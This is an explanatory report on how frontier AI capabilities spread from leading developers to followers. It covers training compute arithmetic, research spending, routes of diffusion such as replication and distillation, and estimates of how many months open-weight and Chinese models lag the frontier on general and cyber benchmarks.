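# How frontier AI capabilities spread to other developers: computing power, tacit knowledge and automated engineering

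## What it takes to build a frontier model, and how the ability spreads

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A few developers build such models first, and others reach the same level some months later. Researchers call this diffusion, though they also use the word for a separate process, the adoption of AI by businesses and the public. The first developer to reach a given level is the leader, a developer that reaches it later is a follower, and the time between them is the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the frontier in early December 2026.

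In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not put the model on general sale. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to launch partners that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. Anthropic also expected other developers, some of them less careful, to gain such capabilities before long. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on what a second company would need to build an equally capable model, and on whether it would need less to match last year's level instead of today's.

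Computing power and know-how are the most likely main barriers to building a frontier model. A company can buy computing power if it has the money and rival governments don't block the sale of chips to it. Know-how is what a developer knows beyond the published record. Some of it is secret, and some is tacit, meaning that its holders could not fully write it down even if they wanted to.

### From raw text to a finished model

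A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The finished weights, also called parameters, are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware and software can run the model without knowing how its developer produced the weights. If the developer lets the public download the file, the model is called an open-weight model.

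Most developers publish little beyond a model's weights, if that. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose team released the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions as well as the weights. The largest has about 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion of them on any one piece of text, a design known as a mixture of experts.

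The K2 team began with pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, while increasing the length of text the model could take in at once.

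Post-training then turns a model that predicts text into one that can carry out tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, perhaps in a software sandbox or with a search engine. An automatic checker scores the results, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The K2 team trained five specialist versions this way, for areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek also trains specialists, but then has a single model learn from their outputs, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

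Developers measure the size of all this in floating-point operations, or FLOP: individual additions and multiplications. The total for a model is its training compute. For pretraining there is a standard approximation, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters used for each token (the active parameters) and T is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For the largest K2-Horizon model, 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula, about four and a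 half times as much.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token than pretraining. Generating the model's attempts takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes 6. Some methods use another 2 to compare the attempts with a reference copy of the model, so the total is 8 or 10. The hardware also runs less efficiently at this stage. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, reports that the chips ran at 21% of their theoretical peak during pretraining and well below 10% during post-training.

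Converting FLOP into dollars requires two more assumptions, about the chips' efficiency and their rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Nvidia's H800 chip runs at 15–35% of its peak performance during pretraining and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under these assumptions, a pretraining run the size of K2-Horizon's largest would cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the difference is that leading developers train larger models. They also spend heavily before they start the final training run, which produces the released model.

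### The experiments before the final run

A pretraining run is too expensive to repeat if it goes wrong, so developers use small models to make the important choices first. The K2 team trained models of several sizes, fitted a rule for how fast the weights should change at each size, and extrapolated it to the full-size model. It chose its data mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale, rather than relying on the small models' scores. A newcomer with the same chips but no trial results would have to guess at both choices or run the trials itself.

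Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to final training runs. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest, more than three-quarters of the total at each company, was experiment compute, which covers trial runs, synthetic data, and models that were never released.

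The percentages are rough. They compare spending rather than operations, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP is probably narrower. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a single family of video models. But the direction of the gap seems reliable, so a developer's published training cost can be a poor guide to what an imitator should budget. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is unusually explicit about what its figures omit. Its table of chip-hours covers only the steps that led to the released model, and leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and trials in which engineers removed one component to see what it contributed.

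The leader had to run experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. A follower that can learn the answer from the leader's papers, products or former staff might skip much of that search. If so, followers should use a larger share of their computing power for final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

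### Four inputs

Ben Cottier studied the spread of large language models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. He divided what a developer needs to build one into computing power, data, algorithmic ideas and skilled people.

Computing power is the easiest input to measure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times what it budgeted for 2025.

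The quality of training data is harder to copy than the quantity. Almost anyone can get the raw text of the web, but developers do their own filtering, choose their own mixture and create their own synthetic examples. The K2 team made about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, which shows that a developer can to some extent turn computing power into data. Developers rarely publish their recipes for doing so. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases for a report in September 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

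Algorithmic ideas include better training procedures, such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. On one translation task, it beat the earlier standard with 61 times less training compute. Algorithmic ideas also include findings about how to use existing procedures. The best-known example is the scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and its training data. They gave developers the confidence to spend far more on the same basic method.

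Cottier calls skilled people "talent", by which he usually means the size of a team multiplied by its average skill. The other three inputs depend on talent because engineers discover the ideas, judge the data, and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. A company short of skilled engineers will therefore get less out of everything else it has bought. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a follower is short of chips or short of people who can use them well.

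### How a model or a method gets from one developer to another

Cottier also drew up a list of the ways in which a model, dataset, piece of code or algorithm passes to someone who did not have it before:

- Open publication: the developer releases it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to put its weights online that month. The model was only slightly less capable than the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, in the Hindustan Times.
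- Replication: another developer sets out to reproduce a particular model by training a new one from scratch with the same design. Cottier counts the attempt as a success if the copy scores within two percentage points of the original.
- Incremental research: a developer makes a modest change to an existing method and gets something at least as good, without trying to copy any one model. Three of the K2-Horizon models borrow their basic dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, and the two largest use a mixture-of-experts design that follows DeepSeek's.
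- Multiple discovery: two developers arrive at the same result independently, usually because both had read the same earlier work.
- Leak: someone with authorised access publishes the thing without permission.
- Theft: an outsider or a spy takes it. (Cottier lists extortion separately.)

These routes require very different resources and skills from the recipient. A company that downloads or steals a model's weights needs no skill in training, but one that replicates the model needs its own chips, data and engineers, and may still fail because the original developer never published some necessary detail. Incremental research requires at least as much skill as replication. Cottier therefore treats it as evidence about replication, since a team that can improve on a method could probably have reproduced it.

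If several developers are about to find an idea independently, keeping it secret delays them only a little. Such multiple discovery is also the hardest route to identify, because researchers who read the same papers cannot easily tell which ideas were their own.

Cottier was 80% confident that publication, replication and incremental research were the most common and most important routes for the models he studied, which resembled OpenAI's GPT-3. He acknowledged that the evidence was biased, because people who steal do not publish what they did. His list also covers only things that can be copied, and omits the skill that engineers take with them when they change jobs.

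Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, has become a more important route since 2022. The developer may be able to get those outputs as a paying customer. Cottier mentioned a version of this as a technique for replication. Unlike ordinary replication, it does not require the follower to know how the leader trained its model, only to collect enough of the model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can speed up the spread of capabilities even from models whose weights are closed.

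### Using, matching and leading

People arguing about whether a capability "has spread" often don't distinguish between using a capable model, building one at a level a leader reached some time ago, and building one at today's frontier.

Using a model takes fewer resources than building one, but running it can still require a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for running them lists 64 or more specialised chips, so most people who could download the weights could not run them. They can instead pay a company that runs the model. Figures from the firm Artificial Analysis, printed in the Hindustan Times, put the cost of a typical test task in July at $0.95 on K3 and $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable. This kind of access depends on a company being willing to sell it. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview to chosen organisations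 because it alone held the weights, but a developer can't restrict a model this way after putting its weights online.

The cost of building a model that matches an older level of capability depends on how old that level is. EngGPT2 took about 250,000 chip-hours and cost an estimated €500,000. Its pretraining used about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek aimed for a much higher level of capability, and judged from reasoning benchmarks that its model trailed the frontier by three to six months.

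A follower may have reached "the same level" in one skill but not in another. K2-Horizon's largest model beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use, while expert-level scientific reasoning remained its main weakness. A lag measured on a single benchmark can therefore make a follower seem closer to the frontier than it is overall.

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from and no results from others to show which experiments to skip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power to compete: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models (distillation). Only invention offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, while replication and distillation mainly help a developer catch up. Even a follower that understood a new model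 perfectly on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader moved on.

Catching up can still be very valuable to a company that wants to lead, because it then needs only one idea that its rivals lack to pull ahead. Cottier calls this leapfrogging. He also describes the opposite strategy, in which a company may deliberately stay a little behind because building models is cheaper there. He calls this drafting, after the way racing cyclists ride close behind a rival to save effort.

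Forecasters care about the distinction because they want to know how many actors will have a given capability, and when. Publishing weights can add thousands of users in a day without adding any developers able to build the next model. Defenders who must fix software before attackers get a model like Mythos need to know when the second and third developers will reach that level, because the fixes must be done by then. The type of barrier also matters. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but if followers mainly lack know-how, a few well-chosen hires might close a gap that looks large.

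## How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about one to ten months. Some of this variation reflects real differences across models and skills, but much of it comes from how researchers measure the lag.

### From test scores to months

Measuring a lag requires a scale for comparing models and a date for each score. A single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) makes a poor scale because once every good model scores 95%, the results no longer separate them. Epoch AI therefore uses the results of many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

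The method comes from educational testing, where examiners may have to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the observed scores at once. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and nobody has to weight the tests by hand. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) prefers the ECI to other indexes partly for these reasons. Epoch anchors the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

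Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data. The first model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, which makes the lag 4.4 months. But K3 also beat GPT-5.3 Codex, the leader before GPT-5.4 Pro, by a point, and counting from that model's release gives 5.3 months. Either figure is defensible, because K3's score falls between those of two successive leaders. The margin of error matters more than this choice, since K3's 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7 would by itself allow a lag of about three to seven months.

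The choice of index can matter as much. scaling01 got the same 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary ECI score, and 6.1 months by comparing straight lines fitted to each country's best models. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent and coding tasks, K3's lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. It repeated the estimate for January to May 2026 and got four months, or 8 points.

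Those 8 points seem to imply a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that speed, the time needed to gain 8 points is:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's definition of catching up. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, refitting the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. A model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. The remaining month or so of the discrepancy probably comes from drawing a straight line through a frontier that moves in jumps.

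The 5% rule makes sense for checking whether the data can rule out that an open-weight model has caught up. If the question is how much earlier a leader first had a given capability, six or seven months is the better answer.

Epoch AI also compared the best Chinese and American models from 2023 to December 2025 and found an average lag of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comparison covers many of the same models as the three-month estimate. But it uses a different rule, under which two models are equal only if they score within one point of each other, and it leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were American and among the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

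### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on public and private tests

The US government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and level with GPT-5. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen before it saw the results, and combined the scores with a simpler version of the same statistical method. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as good as American models only two months older.

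The gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widest on a test whose questions are private. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software problems, DeepSeek's model solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, models have to rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The models differed little on three sets of competition mathematics problems, with both scoring at least 96% on each.

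CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and Epoch's estimate of four months conflict less than they appear to, because CAISI tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whereas Epoch tracked whichever open-weight model was best on each day. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2, just short of GPT-5's 150, which puts it about eight and a half months behind the frontier. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0 and was five months behind. A difference of less than two points changed the lag by more than three months because the frontier score barely rose between August and November 2025.

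Across a wider set of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 also trailed by less on public questions (roughly four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten). This may be because followers tune their models to the public tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers do concentrate slightly more on benchmarks, since they want to be seen close behind the best closed models, but that it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone.

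The more innocent explanation, a badly configured host, can't account for CAISI's result. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and configuration errors there can lower a model's score. But CAISI ran the model on cloud servers it had set up itself and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

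Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Cyber skills

Defenders preparing for a second Mythos care more about the lag in cyber skills than about the general lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which is only four months older. The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar result in July. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so followers seemed to be catching up. But it warned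 that this did not show whether they could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Kimi K3 was the first test of that. In a joint evaluation in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models. On the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did about 20 times. K3's overall cyber score is based only on this set of flaws. The evaluators called their results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

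Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate, reporting that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills. (On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.) Lyptus Research, as covered by The Decoder, estimated a lag of 5.7 months by comparing how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that each model can complete. The two cyber estimates use different tests, and together they suggest a lag of about half a year, with the lag for longer attacks near the upper end of these estimates.

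### Whether the lag is shrinking

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that followers are catching up faster over time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks. They measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each era. Open-weight models took more than a year, until July 2024, to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era.

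Three data points are few to base a law on, and the choice of starting model affects all of them. The third era could equally begin with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass it, which is more than half of the 8.5 months. The choice of benchmarks matters too. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8, so the lag did not shrink between the second era and the third. The large drop came earlier, since the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4 on that index, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, took 16 months.

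Even that change doesn't mean followers have come closer in capability, because the lag in months can shrink while the difference between the models stays the same or grows. When Llama 3.1-405B finally passed GPT-4, it was only one point below the best model of the day, because the frontier had hardly moved. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year after them. A follower 7 points behind would have been 14 months behind at the old speed, and is six months behind at the new one.

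CAISI's evaluations are consistent with the lag shrinking modestly during 2026, from eight months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to six for GLM-5.2. In its December 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, was still worse at software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. But CAISI changed its benchmarks over this period, and the models come from different companies, so two or three results don't establish a trend.

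### What release dates hide

All these estimates start the clock when a leader releases a model, although the leader may have had it for months. If both developers hold finished models back, then:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Delays before public release can be long. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public could not buy a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, until June 9. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay from the end of training to public sale at 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If a follower matched Fable 5 five months after it went on sale and released its own model immediately, the real lag, counted from the end of training, would be almost nine months.

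scaling01 guesses that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add about another month to the lag. Cloutier and colleagues reply that delays before release are not new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it. This is a good argument that the delays did not create the downward trend they see, but the measured lag in any given year would still be too short.

Epoch AI's comparison leaves out models without enough public results, and Epoch acknowledges that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. These omissions and the tuning to public tests both make followers look closer than they are. Errors in the other direction seem smaller. For example, UK AISI says it probably underrated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

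The estimates also measure how long ago a leader had the capability that followers have now. If a leader has just made a sudden advance, followers could take much longer than that to match it. On a version of the index that covers only cyber skills, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If followers stay six or seven months behind that trend, they will need more than a year to match Mythos Preview.

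For general capability, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and predicted that a Chinese model would equal Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The 90% range ran from late December 2026 to June 2027. The predicted date may be too late. If Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro also held on the ECI, Moonshot would have passed Mythos Preview's level by early December.

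### Cottier's forecast, four years on

Cottier's earlier case studies of GPT-3, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, found that DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It took 23 months before outsiders could download, on approval, a model as good as GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that nobody had built such a model without involving a company that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million. *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance* (Cottier, 2022) argued that rising costs would make future models harder to replicate. Together, the two papers imply that a few rich developers would keep pace with each other while the rest fell behind.

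The ECI allows a rough check. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in the summer of 2026, with Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. For some other developers, the table shows each developer's best score by mid-August and the first model from any developer to score at least as high.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | First model at that level | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
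| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 (August 2026) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 6 |
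| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 147.8 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 10 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 143.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 14 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 142.5 | o1 (December 2024) | 16 |

Some developers did fall behind. The French company Mistral trailed the world's best model by 2.5 points in July 2024 and by 19 points in April 2026. Staying close also now costs far more than Cottier's $10 million. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than ten times that amount on research computing and still trailed by ten and seven months, respectively.

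The forecast was less accurate about who would keep up. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were as close to the frontier as Google, xAI and Meta, although Google had led as recently as November 2025 and its entry here comes from its line of smaller models. The wait for a downloadable equivalent fell from 23 months to well under a year, even on the private tests and even as costs rose. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the others train on, was 14 months behind, perhaps because it has not tried to lead.

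## The computing power needed to reach a level first, and to reach it later

Training a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) modelled how such falling costs spread capabilities. In their model, small developers can keep reaching levels that only a rich developer could once afford, yet never take the lead.

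### Who gains when training gets cheaper

In the model, the price of chips determines how many operations a developer can buy with a given budget, and the quality of the algorithms determines the level of performance those operations produce. As chips and algorithms improve, any fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements raise the level that a fixed budget can reach, which they call the performance effect, and the richest developer benefits from that as much as anyone.

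Suppose a large company, a mid-sized one and a university group each spend a constant amount every year. The large company is the first to train a model that can, for example, find serious flaws in software. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the mid-sized company can afford to do the same a year or two later, and the university group eventually can too. But by then the large company has used the same advances to build something that neither of the others can match.

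In practice, leaders increase their spending over time, and followers miss some improvements. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers. Google, Amazon and Meta design some of their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost outsiders. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect these factors to widen the gap between leaders and followers beyond what the simple version of their model predicts.

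### How long a smaller budget takes

If costs and budgets change at steady rates, two short formulas describe the race:

cost of a fixed level after t years = C₀ / rᵗ

leader's spending after t years = S₀ × gᵗ

Here C₀ is what the level cost when the leader first reached it, and r is the factor by which a dollar's worth of training improves each year. S₀ is the leader's spending at the start and g is its yearly growth. A follower with a tenth of the leader's original budget can afford the level once rᵗ reaches 10, so it has to wait:

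t = ln 10 / ln r

Suppose that each year chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar and better software cuts the work needed to a third. The software figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimated how fast algorithms were making models cheaper to run, so it may not hold for training. With these numbers, r is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2, and the follower waits about 19 months. If the follower also triples its budget every year, the ratio of cost to budget falls by a factor of 12.6 a year, and the wait drops to 11 months.

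Current estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year and that frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. The rate of software progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates to a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget.

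| Yearly gain from software | r, including cheaper chips | Wait with a fixed budget (months) | Wait if the budget grows 3.5-fold a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 69 | 17 |
| 2-fold | 3.0 | 25 | 12 |
| 10-fold | 14.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 50-fold | 74.5 | 6 | 5 |

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by four months on Epoch AI's lenient rule and by six or seven on a stricter one. Cheaper chips can't explain lags that short, since even a follower whose budget grew as fast as the leader's would need 17 months. If software improves tenfold a year, the predicted lag is close to the observed ones. But software progress doesn't come with the chips a follower buys, so its engineers have to learn or invent the new methods, or get some of the benefit by training on a better model's outputs.

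The tenfold figure is also partly circular as an explanation. Researchers often estimate software progress by picking a capability level and seeing how much less training compute later models needed to reach it. If the later developers got there by copying unpublished methods or by distillation, the estimate counts that as software progress too. (Some of the studies try to exclude distilled models, and still find very fast progress.)

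The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures this catch-up rate using only the models that needed the least compute to reach each level. It finds that the compute needed for a given level halves about every two months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute a level requires today would have enough in under seven months, without cheaper chips or a larger budget. Leaders can't count on progress that fast, because some of it probably comes from followers learning from them.

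A follower that can't raise its budget will keep reaching levels the leader has already reached, but it will fall further behind. With software improving tenfold a year, the follower's effective compute (training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it) grows 14.9-fold a year, while the leader's grows about 52-fold. Each year the follower covers about eight months of the leader's progress, so its lag grows by almost four months.

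### What matching models used

The table uses Epoch AI's data to compare the final training runs of some models with similar scores on its capabilities index. The scores come from the May 2026 edition of the index. The last columns give the leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's and the time between the two releases.

| Follower | FLOP | Index | Leader | FLOP | Index | Compute ratio | Months between releases |
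|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 119 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 | 8 | 3 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly below GPT-5, but their 90% intervals overlap almost entirely. The compute figures are less certain. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative" because neither OpenAI nor xAI has said how much compute it used. It labels the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet "likely" and the one for DeepSeek-R1 "confident", so the third pair has the most reliable compute figures.

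The 119-fold ratio for Grok 4 reflects xAI's efficiency more than the compute needed to catch up. Sixteen days after Grok 4 came out, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored within two points of it using about a hundredth of the compute. Alibaba had almost no time to learn from Grok 4. Epoch AI itself thinks xAI's models of that period were probably inefficient for their size.

The other two ratios are harder to dismiss. If general software progress alone had let Moonshot match GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute in under six months, software would have to improve about 170-fold a year, well outside Epoch's range. Some of the excess must come from errors in the compute estimate and from GPT-5's slightly higher score. The rest suggests either that Moonshot used its chips more efficiently than OpenAI or that it borrowed from stronger models.

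A follower can borrow from a leader through distillation, which means training on answers from the leader's model. The follower's compute total doesn't include the operations the leader used to build that model, although they helped produce the answers. Epoch AI reviewed the patchy evidence in April 2026 and guessed that distillation could save a follower several times its training compute across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten times.

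The same data show the performance effect when compute is nearly constant. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek raised its score by 4.3 points while using only 5% more compute in its final training run. The frontier rises by about 7 points in six months, so DeepSeek improved at more than half that pace.

Computing power still mattered a great deal at any one time. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model trained with less than a thirteenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, two days before GPT-5. It scored 140.8, nine points below GPT-5. Because the same company trained both models, differences in know-how should explain less of this gap than they would between rivals. However, OpenAI had good reason to keep its best methods out of a model that anyone could download and study.

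### The experiments a follower might skip

The FLOP figures above cover only final training runs, a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. The rest of that spending was roughly $4.5 billion at OpenAI, $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai. Most of the cost of being first may therefore come from searching for methods that work.

A follower's savings could be large. Suppose a leader has ten plausible ideas for improving its next model and must spend $50 million testing each, but only one works. A follower that learns which one can pay for a single test, or go straight to the final run. Knowing that an approach works helps even without the details. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, other developers learned that the approach was worth a serious effort.

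MiniMax's accounts seem to show such a saving, since final runs took 22.6% of its research computing budget and only 9.6% of OpenAI's. That also fits Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in order to train on them. But about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only place the cost of that model somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, much like Z.ai's. (That is probably too low, because the experiments for those models are still in the total.)

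Z.ai's share is uncertain because the company disclosed what it paid other firms for computing services but not what it spent on its own research hardware. The periods also differ, since OpenAI's figure is for 2024 and the Chinese companies' accounts run into 2025.

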